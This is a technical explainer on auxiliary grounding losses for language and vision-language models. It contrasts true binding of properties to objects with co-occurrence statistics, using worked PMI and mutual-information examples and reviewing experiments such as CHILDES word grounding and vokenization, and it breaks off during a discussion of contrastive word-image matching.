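# Auxiliary grounding losses in language models, and the tests that tell concept binding from co-occurrence

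## What is an auxiliary grounding loss, and what would count as binding?

An auxiliary grounding loss is an extra term in a language model's training objective. The ordinary objective scores the model on how well it predicts text. The extra term scores it on predicting something about what the text refers to, such as which part of a photograph shows the cat mentioned in a caption, or whether a door in a story is locked at a given moment. Some researchers use a looser target, the concept a word expresses. Researchers add these terms because a model can write fluently about a scene and still get wrong which thing in it has which property. It is uncertain how much an extra term corrects this, since a model can often score well on it by learning which words and things usually go together.

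### Next-token prediction and the second loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights of its network, so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. For a text of T tokens the next-token loss is

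L_next-token = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Each term of the sum is the surprisal of one token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits.

In an example from *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026), the starting model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of about 32% each after the words "practice the following sun". The next word in the text was "safety", so the next-token loss on that word was about 1.6 bits. Training on this loss lowers the probability of "protection" just as it would for a word that made no sense there. The loss depends only on the string of words, not on anything about sunlight or skin.

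The same holds for vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Such a model divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a visual token, in the same sequence as the words. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) write the next-token loss for these models as an average over the tokens of the answer. The model conditions on the image, but the loss has no terms for image positions.

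An auxiliary loss adds a second score:

L = L_next-token + λ L_aux

The weight λ is a positive number that the researchers choose. At each step, training moves every parameter a little way against the gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇L = ∇L_next-token + λ ∇L_aux

A parameter that influences both losses therefore moves under both, while a parameter that influences only one moves under that one.

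The model in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022) shows this division clearly. It has an encoder, which turns the text so far into vectors, and a decoder, which turns those vectors into the next sentence. The paper adds a second decoder, trained to write out facts about the entities in the text from the same vectors. The text loss updates the encoder and the original decoder, while the state loss updates the encoder and the added decoder. For the added decoder to succeed, the encoder's vectors have to contain information about the entities. The original decoder then has access to that information, but the state loss doesn't train it to use the information.

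Other designs add less to the model. In *Vokenization*, Tan and Bansal (2020) added a single linear layer that uses the model's internal vector for each token to predict which of 50,000 images goes with it. They worked with BERT, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Their λ multiplies the language term, so a larger λ gives the images less weight. Zheng and Shani computed the probability of each concept from the model's own next-token distribution, without adding an output module, so both losses run through the same output layer and update the same weights. They set λ to 0.6 and included a third term, with weight 0.5, that keeps the model close to its original predictions wherever there is no concept to predict.

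The weight of the concept loss on any one word depends on the share of positions that have a concept target, as well as on λ. Zheng and Shani average each loss over its own positions, and only certain nouns, verbs and adjectives have a concept target. If one position in ten had a target and λ were 0.6, each concept term would weigh six times as much as each next-token term.

The two losses also need different data. Next-token prediction needs only text, or text with images. The auxiliary loss needs an annotation for each target, which can be expensive, so it often covers only a fraction of the training set. Li and her co-authors, for example, obtained their improvements in fine-tuning with 500 annotated examples. The annotations serve as targets only during training. The finished model takes the same inputs and produces text in the same way as a model trained without the auxiliary loss.

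In a vision-language model, the auxiliary loss can also train image representations that the next-token loss barely affects. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, point out that the last layer's vectors at image positions are not used to predict the next token, so the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to them is exactly zero. Next-token training can shape the image positions only indirectly, through attention, which lets one position in the sequence draw information from another. The attention weights from text to most image patches are small, so the training signal that reaches those patches is weak. Their auxiliary loss scores the last layer's image vectors directly, so its signal doesn't have to pass through attention from text.

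### The symbol grounding problem

The motivation for such a loss predates language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning that belongs to the system and does not depend on the people who interpret it. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains unknown characters only with other unknown characters. Harnad proposed starting from perception. "Iconic representations", analog copies of what the senses receive, let a creature compare one horse with another. "Categorical representations", or feature detectors, pick out what horses have in common and mules or donkeys lack. The name "horse" attaches to the output of such a detector, and names grounded this way can then combine into descriptions that give further symbols their meaning. He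 considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restated the grounding problem for language models, which compute over vectors rather than discrete symbols. They found five notions of grounding in the literature (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argued that referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about, is central. What creates that connection remains controversial, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) note in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, and so does the claim that text alone can create it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Work on auxiliary losses can use a more modest definition of grounding as a connection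 between words and things outside the text, such as images or the state of a scene.

### Kinds of thing, particular objects and predictions

Even on that definition, people who say that a model grounds its words may mean quite different things. Suppose a model receives a picture of a blue cube beside a red ball. It may have learned from earlier pictures that "cube" goes with cubes and "red" with red surfaces. Each of these links connects a word type to a kind of thing. It applies to all pictures and doesn't specify which object in this one is red. Harnad's categorical representations provide links of this sort, since a horse detector responds to horses in general.

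A test of typical colours measures the same sort of knowledge. Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021), in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, asked models to name the usual colour of 109 kinds of thing, each with a colour that at least 8 of 11 annotators agreed on. The right answer for a banana is yellow, so a model could answer all 109 questions correctly and still call a green banana yellow when shown one.

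Binding is a link between a word or property and the particular object it belongs to in the present context. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe it as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects when a scene contains several. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate the need for it with two images, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. A model that binds attaches "red" to the square in the first image and to the circle in the second. The link must also hold when it conflicts with the pairings that were common in training. If nearly every square in training was red, the model still has to attach "blue" to a blue square.

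A model may bind correctly somewhere in its network without using the result when it predicts text. Its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an output, may encode that the cube is blue while the sentence it produces follows the more familiar pairing. There is some evidence of this gap. Huang and colleagues studied Vision Transformers, networks that many vision-language models use to process images, and found that the vectors for the image patches, taken together, encode binding almost perfectly. Yet systems built on such networks often assign a feature to the wrong object. These observations come from different systems, so they do not show where the failure occurs, but they make it unsafe to infer correct answers from correct internal information.

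Evidence that a model uses a scene to predict words also does not show that it binds properties to objects. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, measured whether models use scenes in this way. They trained models on transcripts of speech with young children, giving each word one token for scene descriptions and an unrelated token for speech. They then compared the surprisal of the spoken word "book" after a scene with a book and after a scene with, say, a toy. Lower surprisal in the matching case shows that the model has connected the two tokens and uses the connection, but a model that merely registers the presence of a book would pass this test.

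### Co-occurrence, and a world of cubes and balls

The rival explanation for a correct answer is nearly always co-occurrence, meaning how often two items appear together in the training data, whatever the relation between them. Co-occurrence can make a model appear to know a good deal about the visible world. Norlund and colleagues trained a model on image captions without the images, and it named the typical colour of 72% of their items. They then removed every caption that mentioned one of the items together with a colour word, about 6% of the total, and a model trained on the rest named the typical colour of 46%.

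The usual measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two items appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

A PMI of zero means the pair occurs exactly as often as expected by chance. A positive value means it occurs more often, and a negative value means it occurs less often.

A world with only two possible scenes is enough to separate PMI from binding. One scene has a red cube and a blue ball, and the other has a blue cube and a red ball. The cube is red in 90% of the training scenes. The model receives a scene and has to complete the sentence "the cube is".

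To compute the PMI of "red" and "cube", pick a scene at random and then one of its two objects at random. The object is a cube half the time and red half the time, so independence would make it a red cube in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases. The actual share is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Hence

PMI(red, cube) = log₂(0.45 / 0.25) = 0.85 bits

For a blue cube the share is 0.05 and the PMI is log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = −2.32 bits. These figures depend on counting by object, which is roughly what happens when captions contain phrases such as "red cube". If we counted by scene instead, "red" and "cube" would occur together in every scene and their PMI would be zero.

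We can use the PMI to work out the best guess of a model that ignores the scene. The probability of red given a cube is p(red) × 2^PMI, which is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. If the model outputs the most probable word, it will output "red" every time. The table compares its results on three test sets with those of a model that binds.

| Model | 90% red cubes, as in training | 50% red cubes | Reversed: every cube is blue |
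|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "red" | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Binds colour to object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binds, but misreads one scene in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last row shows a limit of the first column, where the test data resemble the training data. In that column, a model that binds with occasional errors gets the same score as a model that ignores the scene. Adding more scenes of the same sort would not distinguish the two models, but the balanced and reversed scenes do.

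### Why a list of features is not enough

A model that uses the scene can still fail if it registers only the set of colors and shapes present. A red cube with a blue ball and a blue cube with a red ball both give {red, blue, cube, ball}, so the model must answer "red" with the same probability, q, in both cases. It is right with probability q when the cube is red and 1 − q when the cube is blue, so its average accuracy over equal numbers of the two scenes is one half for every value of q. More training or a larger network would not help, because the set does not record which color belongs to which object. On the training data, where 90% of the cubes are red, accuracy is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. This model therefore does best in training when it behaves exactly like the one that always answers "red".

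Huang and colleagues generalize this by describing a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F records which features are present, and the object code O records which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. In the world of cubes and balls, F has entries for red, blue, cube and ball, and it is (1, 1, 1, 1) in every scene. O has entries for red cube, blue cube, red ball and blue ball, and it is (1, 0, 0, 1) for one scene and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the other. You can work out F from O, but not O from F.

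They define the binding information in a representation Z as the mutual information between O and Z, that is, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H is entropy, the average surprisal of the possible outcomes. With 90% red cubes, H(O) is 0.47 bits per scene; with a balanced set it is 1 bit. A representation that determines which object is red contains all of the binding information, while one that depends only on the features contains none, because the features are the same in every scene. The low entropy of the training data also means that binding can reduce a model's next-token loss only slightly. On the reversed set, every scene is the same, so H(O) is zero and the measure can't detect binding. Accuracy on reversed scenes is informative only because the model learned its associations from other data.

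In less artificial scenes, the features present vary and carry some information about the objects. For example, a scene with no red in it cannot contain a red cube. Huang and colleagues therefore also define a stricter quantity that subtracts the information Z carries about the features, I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z). The two quantities are equal for the cubes and balls because F never changes.

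The same difficulty appears when the model uses vectors instead of sets. If it represents each object as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the scene as the sum of its objects, then

(red + cube) + (blue + ball) = (blue + cube) + (red + ball)

and the scenes are again the same. Cognitive scientists call a code of this type compositional, because objects with a feature in common have partly overlapping representations. A conjunctive code gives each combination a representation of its own and avoids the confusion, at a price: ten colours and ten shapes need a hundred distinct representations where a compositional code needs twenty. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model, is closer to the compositional pattern. Its internal vectors for two objects with one feature in common were more alike than those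 for objects with none, and less alike than those for identical ones. The paper's hypothesis is that this overlap causes binding errors. The similarities are what one would expect if that is right, though they would look the same if the errors had another source.

A compositional code can still support binding if the model keeps its objects apart. A vision-language model has a separate vector for each image patch and need not add them all together. Assouel and colleagues found that such models track objects by position, using spatial indices that do not depend on what the objects are, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. Position is easily lost when a network compresses the image. Huang and colleagues found that in the Vision Transformers they examined, the single vector summarising the whole image held less than half of the binding information.

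These failures also occur outside artificial scenes. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that the binding problem explains many of the errors that vision-language models make in counting objects, locating them and drawing visual analogies. They compare these errors with the limits of rapid, feedforward processing in the human brain. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) describes models that give the wrong colour for an object. It calls this tendency concept association bias and treats it as an instance of the binding problem. Fine-tuning the models did not remove the bias, and accuracy on images with two objects mostly fell.

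### What the auxiliary target specifies

A second loss can teach binding only if its target differs between the two scenes of the small world, because an identical target would not train the model to distinguish them. Existing targets fall into four kinds.

- A whole image tells the model which picture goes with a word, as in the work of Tan and Bansal or of Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, but does not mark where in the picture the referent is.
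- An image region, the target in both losses by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, marks the patches that matter for a word or an answer and can thus separate the cube's part of the picture from the ball's.
- A concept label derived from text, such as the synonym groups of Zheng and Shani or of *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), tells the model which other words could express the same meaning, and would normally be the same for "red" whichever object is red.
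- An entity's state, which Li and her co-authors supplied as short sentences about the things in a story or game, says outright which property belongs to which thing at that point in the text.

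## Does next-token prediction alone already tie words to referents?

Annotations for an auxiliary loss are expensive, so the loss is only justified if it teaches a model something that next-token prediction would not. Some of what researchers want from such losses seems to appear without them. The most controlled evidence comes from the experiment by Wu and colleagues on speech with young children, in which models trained only to predict the next token learned to use a description of the scene to predict what someone would say. It is harder to tell whether these models learned more than frequent pairings.

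### One token for the book, another for the word

The transcripts come from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations between children and their caregivers. They include both speech and notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Wu and colleagues gave each word one token for notes and an unrelated token for speech, so a model could not copy the word from the note and had to learn that the two tokens go together.

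The test covered 100 nouns that young children typically learn, such as "spoon", "train" and "elephant", with ten templates each. A template pairs a short note about the scene with an utterance that stops just before the noun. For "book", the note might be that the child asked for a new book in the matched context and a new toy in the mismatched one, with the utterance "I love this" in both. The templates did not appear in the training data.

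The grounding information gain of a noun v is its average surprisal in mismatched contexts minus its average surprisal in matched ones:

G(v) = (1/N) Σ [ s(v | scene with u, utterance n) − s(v | scene with v, utterance n) ]

Here s is the surprisal of the spoken word, u is some other object, and the sum runs over the N templates. Suppose a model gives "book" a probability of 1/4 after the matched note and 1/32 after the mismatched one. The surprisals are 2 and 5 bits, so the gain is 3 bits, meaning the book in the scene made the word eight times as probable. A model that ignored the scene would have a gain of zero, even if it accurately estimated how often people say "book", because the word and the utterance are the same in both contexts.

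Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, showed the gain, and so did Mamba-2, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state. In both, surprisal fell steadily during training in the matched contexts but levelled off early at a high value in the mismatched ones. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, had nearly the same surprisal in the two contexts. Their explanation is that an LSTM compresses its input as it goes along and cannot look up an earlier token by its content.

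### What a falling correlation can show

A model could produce this gain by memorising which tokens tend to occur together. To check, Wu and colleagues divided the training text into chunks of 512 tokens and counted, for each noun, the chunks that contained both its scene token and its spoken token. At each checkpoint they fitted a straight line predicting the gain from the logarithm of this count. The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in gain between nouns that the line accounts for. In Transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. In the LSTM, R² kept rising, although there was little gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that Transformers and Mamba-2 rely first on co-occurrence and later on richer features.

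The measurements do not establish this, because a learner that tracks only co-occurrence can produce the same curve. Suppose it strengthens the link between two tokens each time they appear together, so that after k co-occurrences its gain is 4(1 − 2^(−k/50)) bits. One pass through the data contains 50 co-occurrences for a rare noun and 500 for a common one. Before training, every gain is zero and co-occurrence explains nothing. After one pass, the gains are 2.0 and 4.0 bits, and co-occurrence explains a good deal. After five passes, they are 3.9 and 4.0 bits. The average gain has risen from 3.0 to 3.9 bits, but the two nouns now differ by only 0.1 bits, and other differences between nouns, such as how well the templates suit them, easily outweigh that gap. R² therefore falls because the common nouns reached their ceiling first.

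In the experiment, the nouns still had an average surprisal of 4.77 at step 20,000, so the Transformer generally assigned them low probabilities. A ceiling effect is still possible, because many nouns can follow "I love this" and the lowest achievable surprisal may be well above zero. The slope of the fitted line would be more informative than R² alone. A flatter line would mean the rare nouns were catching up, while a line that stayed steep as the points scattered more widely would mean something other than co-occurrence was affecting the gain.

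The way of counting matters too. A scene token and a spoken token 400 positions apart count the same as two that are nearly adjacent, although the nearby pair is likely to be far more useful for prediction. The count also takes no account of how common each token is by itself. Suppose the training text has 10,000 chunks, and consider two nouns whose tokens share 200 of them:

| Noun | Chunks with scene token | Chunks with spoken token | Shared chunks expected by chance | Actual shared chunks | PMI |
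|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hand" | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 bits |
| "giraffe" | 250 | 250 | 6.25 | 200 | 5 bits |

The regression predicts the same gain for both nouns because their shared counts are equal. A model that had learned only PMI would show a large gain for "giraffe" and none for "hand", so its results would depart from the regression line even though they came entirely from co-occurrence.

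Every test noun occurred at least 100 times in the transcripts in each of its two forms, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can connect a thing and a word that never appeared together in its training data. Researchers could test this by deleting every chunk that contains both tokens of a chosen noun, much as Norlund and colleagues deleted captions that paired an object with a colour.

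The experiment rules out several simpler explanations. The models could not have matched identical tokens or recalled the test sentences, and the subtraction would have cancelled out a preference for common words. The experiment shows that next-token prediction is enough to make a Transformer use what is in the scene. But the link between the two tokens may be only a learned association, and a model could pass the test without binding properties to objects.

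### The attention heads that carry the link

Wu and colleagues also looked for the link inside the network. Each Transformer layer computes attention in several separate components called heads. For each head, they combined the attention weights with the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss depends on each weight, a measure called saliency. They called a head an "aggregate" head if at least 30% of its saliency ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken noun. At step 500, test contexts averaged fewer than 0.1 aggregate heads. By step 20,000, they averaged 6.7, mostly in the middle layers of a twelve-layer network.

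Setting the outputs of these few heads to zero at step 20,000 raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which is worse than the intact model's 5.30 at step 10,000, halfway through training. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers left surprisal almost unchanged, at 4.76. Disabling "gather" heads, which collect information at the scene token in earlier layers, had no such effect. The paper suggests that the test sentences were too simple to require gather heads.

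This is causal evidence that the model looks up the object in the scene when it predicts the word, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation between gain and word counts. But some rise was to be expected, because the selection criterion favours heads whose attention the loss depends on. The heads also do not help to decide between association and something richer. Even a model that had only memorised that the scene token for "book" goes with the spoken word "book" would need some component to carry the information from the note to the place where it predicts the word.

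### The same test with photographs

In the CHILDES experiment the scene is text, because someone watched the child, recognised a book and typed "book". Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be viewed as a study of how symbols connect to each other. They call this "symbol binding", a different sense of "binding" from the binding of properties to objects. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and questions such as "what is it?". The image vectors came from DINOv2, a vision network that learns from images without captions, so the link to words had to form in the language model. For the mismatched context, they used an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph that showed the object.

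The gain again grew during training while R² peaked early and then declined, but the effect was somewhat smaller than with text. For the photographs, a head counted as an aggregate head if the share of its saliency coming from patches inside a box around the object met a threshold of 70% or 90%. The results of disabling the heads that met the 70% threshold were as follows.

| Training step | Untouched | Random heads disabled | Aggregate heads disabled |
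|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.21 | 9.95 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 9.42 |
| 300,000 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

At step 20,000 the aggregate heads mattered no more than any others, and they came to matter more only with further training. By the end, an average of about 34 heads passed the 70% threshold, so the mechanism was less concentrated than in the text experiment. An average of about 13 heads passed the 90% threshold, and disabling them gave 8.40, compared with 7.87 for disabling random heads.

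A model whose loss has no terms for image positions can still learn to use the right part of a picture when it names an object. A lower surprisal for "dog" when the picture contains a dog is therefore evidence that an auxiliary loss on images has worked only if the drop is larger than in a model trained without that loss.

### Whether text could be enough

Both experiments gave the models some record of the scene, which most training text lacks. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether a model can learn what words mean from text alone. The best-known argument that it cannot is by Bender and Koller (2020), who imagine a very intelligent octopus. As Ramidi and Scharp retell it, two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable, and the octopus taps the cable. It learns the statistical patterns of their messages so well that it can imitate them. Then one islander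 sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand the message because it has never come across coconuts or catapults. In their view, no amount of linguistic form supplies the connection to things outside language.

Ramidi and Scharp reply that the patterns in the messages did not arise by accident. They build on a remark by the philosopher Anders Søgaard that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. People who talk about a hike use words like "mountain" and "trail" because hikes involve mountains and trails. Patterns among things cause patterns in human experience, which cause patterns among words. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a language model's words need only co-occurrence patterns with this sort of causal history to be grounded.

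Their evidence is that networks trained separately on text and on images arrange concepts in similar ways. In one of the studies they review, by Schnaus and colleagues, an algorithm matched image categories to words using only the distances between concepts within each network, without any paired examples. It got up to 100% of the matches right in a small test with ten categories. A classifier built on the same principle labelled 51.1% of images correctly on a standard ten-category benchmark, where guessing would give 10%. Ramidi and Scharp infer that an octopus with a camera could line up its own images with the islanders' words and so find out what a coconut looks like before it had seen one.

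The camera is important because it gives the octopus its own access to the things the messages mention. Without that access, Bender and Koller could accept that the messages mirror the structure of the world and still deny that the octopus knows what any of them is about. The disagreement is over whether a system can inherit reference from the people who produced its data. Similar arrangements of concepts do not settle this, although they make it easier to see what the system might inherit. Ramidi and Scharp also acknowledge that part of the similarity could come from the mathematical methods that produce the vectors.

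On either view, the model depends on people who saw the mountains, chose which features to name and wrote the sentences. Harnad still holds in *Language writ large* (2025) that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity to connect words to their referents through perception and action. He suggests that some of the coherence in their output comes from constraints inherent in human language at a large scale. For a related reason, Wu and Xiao avoided language models in their study of self-reference, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026). A model trained on human text may use the word "I" because people do, so they trained agents that had to develop their own signals. Similarly, a model may describe lemons as sour because people who tasted lemons wrote about it.

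The dispute is also more about words in general than about particular things. Co-occurrence with the right causes does not explain binding, even if it explains how "cube" can be about cubes and "red" about red things.

### What text conveys about the senses

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, leaves the philosophical question open and asks one that experiments can answer: whether the concepts of an ungrounded model differ measurably from those of a grounded one. If they do, the two cannot be equally good models of the human mind. If they do not, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for those concepts.

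Text conveys at least some of the structure of perceptual concepts. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites work by Patel and Pavlick in which text-only models generalised spatial directions and could reason about navigation with words like "left". However, directions are defined largely by their relations to one another, and tastes and textures might be harder to learn from descriptions.

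Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on about 4,442 words. They used existing ratings of how strongly people experience a concept through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. Seven other ratings covered properties such as emotional tone, size and how easy something is to imagine. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to four models, then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of ratings on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

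| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and motor rating. Both fell furthest short on taste, followed by smell. GPT-3.5 fell short by 2.79 standard deviations on taste and 2.26 on smell, compared with 1.44 on vision.

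Training on images seemed to help. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and found the greatest improvement on ratings closely associated with vision in people, such as imageability. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across ratings, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of images, because the models in each pair differ in other ways that their developers have not fully disclosed. The shortfall for taste also shrank from 2.79 standard deviations in GPT-3.5 to 0.05 in GPT-4, although pictures do not convey taste directly. Gemini, which learned from images and video, still missed the human level on all six senses.

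Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to text in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. They collected ratings of Mandarin words from 378 native speakers and used simple regression to predict them from vectors learned from text. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order of words and 0 no relation. As a rough comparison, the new human ratings also correlated at 0.62 on average with those of an earlier Chinese study that used the same eleven scales, though on fewer words. Vision and hearing were again easier to predict than taste and smell.

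The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Xu and colleagues prompted each model for a number, so the model had to have the information and also use the scale as people do. Chen and colleagues trained a regression on human ratings to extract the information from the vectors. A model's vectors can therefore contain more information about the senses than its answers show. The weak results for taste and smell may also have a statistical cause. Most words have little to do with either sense (the average taste rating in the Mandarin data was 0.51 out of 5), so there are few differences between words to predict.

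If the information is partly there, a little direct training might bring it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* Before fine-tuning, the model's vision ratings correlated at −0.08 with human ratings, even though it can process images. After fine-tuning on human ratings of English words, the correlation exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales, while taste improved only from 0.36 to 0.56. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also improved the ratings of English words. The improvement extended to the body-movement scales, which the Dutch data did not include, perhaps because ratings of senses and movements tend to be correlated.

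A version of the model trained on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge improved much less at giving ratings, and on five of the eleven scales it was no better than the original. Wu, Conde and colleagues describe the successful fine-tuning as a reorganisation of the model's semantic space, but they measured that space through the model's ratings. The model may instead have learned to express what it already knew as ratings. For the same reason, a good score on an auxiliary loss may not show that the model's semantic space has changed.

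## How is a language model trained to predict the images or objects its words refer to?

*Learning Language through Pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015) describes an early example of a language model that also learns to predict the vector of an image. *Learning Zero-Shot Multifaceted Visually Grounded Word Embeddings via Multi-Task Training* (Shahmohammadi, Lensch and Baayen, 2021) groups it with other hybrid methods that learn from text and images together. Three designs from 2020 to 2024 use different targets: a photograph retrieved for each word, the photograph that belongs to a caption, and a box around the object a word refers to. Researchers tested them on networks with at most about 200 million parameters, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and learn from far more text. The experiments are still useful for comparing what a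 model can learn from each kind of target.

### A photograph for every token

Image captions pair words with pictures, but there are too few of them to train a general language model, and they do not resemble other text. Tan and Bansal counted about 120 million tokens in the available caption-like datasets, compared with 3.3 billion in BERT's training data. They also estimated that only about 28% of the tokens in English Wikipedia are visually grounded, which they defined as appearing more than 100 times in a standard set of captions.

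Their solution, vokenization, was to learn from captions how to match words to images and then use the result to label ordinary text. The matching model turns a word in its sentence into a vector f and an image into a vector g, both of length 1, and scores the pair by their inner product, r = f · g. For each caption, Tan and Bansal paired every word w_i with the caption's own image x and with a random other image x′, and minimised

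L_match = Σ max{0, 0.5 − r(w_i, x) + r(w_i, x′)}

A word adds nothing to this loss when its own image scores at least 0.5 higher than the other image. If its own image scores 0.6 and the other scores 0.3, the word adds 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2.

The trained matching model then went through Wikipedia and gave each token the highest-scoring of 50,000 photographs, which Tan and Bansal call its "voken". The word's vector depends on the sentence, so the same word can receive different photographs in different places. Finally, they trained a new BERT from scratch to predict both the masked words and the vokens:

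L = −Σ_(all tokens) log p(voken_i | masked text) − λ Σ_(masked tokens) log q(word_i | masked text)

They set λ to 1 without tuning it. The first sum covers every token, including words like "the" and "by" that have no obvious picture.

Tan and Bansal fine-tuned the models on seven language tasks, none of which involves images. With vokens, the average score rose from 79.4 to 82.1 for a twelve-layer BERT and from 77.6 to 80.6 for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The models without vokens had about 10% more training steps to make up for the extra computation that vokens require.

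### Random, shuffled and sentence-level labels

A second target might help for reasons unrelated to pictures, such as more stable training. Tan and Bansal therefore trained the twelve-layer BERT with several substitutes for the vokens. The table gives the scores on four tasks: judging a sentence's sentiment, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

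| Second target | Sentiment | Answers | Duplicates | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| Random image numbers | 89.1 | 87.6 | 86.6 | 80.0 |
| Vokens shuffled within each batch | 89.2 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 80.2 |
| The tokens themselves | 89.7 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 80.8 |
| Image chosen from the word alone | 89.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| One image per sentence, predicted once | 88.3 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
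| One image per sentence, predicted at each token | 88.9 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 80.2 |
| Vokens | 92.2 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 82.6 |

Random labels contain no information about the text, yet they raised the score on duplicate questions by 3.4 points. The baseline was probably weak on that task, because a six-layer BERT trained on much less text, also without vokens, reached 87.1. On the other three tasks, the model with no second target averaged 85.5, random and shuffled labels averaged 85.6, and vokens averaged 87.8. A model trained to predict the tokens themselves, which mostly means copying the input, averaged 86.4, so it achieved about 40% of the vokens' gain with no visual content.

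The rest of the gain depends on which image is paired with which word, but it may still not come from vision. The matching model takes its word vectors from a BERT already trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Each voken is computed from one of these vectors, so a new model trained to predict vokens may be learning what the older BERT learned from text. Tan and Bansal also tried choosing images from the word alone, by counting words in captions, without BERT. Models trained with these labels averaged 85.2 on the three tasks, slightly worse than with no labels at all. This is only a partial check, because these labels also don't depend on the rest of the sentence, which could explain the poor result equally well. A better control would replace each photograph with a group of similar BERT vectors and leave everything else unchanged.

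In support of the visual explanation, Tan and Bansal note that the inference task, whose texts contain more visually grounded words, gained 3.2 points, while the question-answering task, based on Wikipedia, gained 0.7. But Zhuang and colleagues point out that each model was fine-tuned on a task's own training data before it was tested, so the scores do not directly show that the vokens improved what the model knew before fine-tuning.

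Even if the whole gain came from vision, vokens could not teach a model to bind. A Wikipedia sentence about a particular cat has no photograph of that cat, so each word's voken shows another scene that suits the word in context. This can help the model distinguish two senses of "down", but it gives no information about the particular thing the sentence describes. The matching model can also assign an image to the wrong word, because it learned from captions in which every word was paired with the whole picture. In a line by Yeats, for example, it assigned the photograph that suited "my love" to "my".

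### Matching early word vectors to images

Zhuang and colleagues started from their 2023 finding that three ways of learning from images and text together (CLIP, GIT and Flamingo) taught a network word meanings less efficiently than text alone. Matching an image to a single word worked surprisingly well, but less well as the network took in more of the caption.

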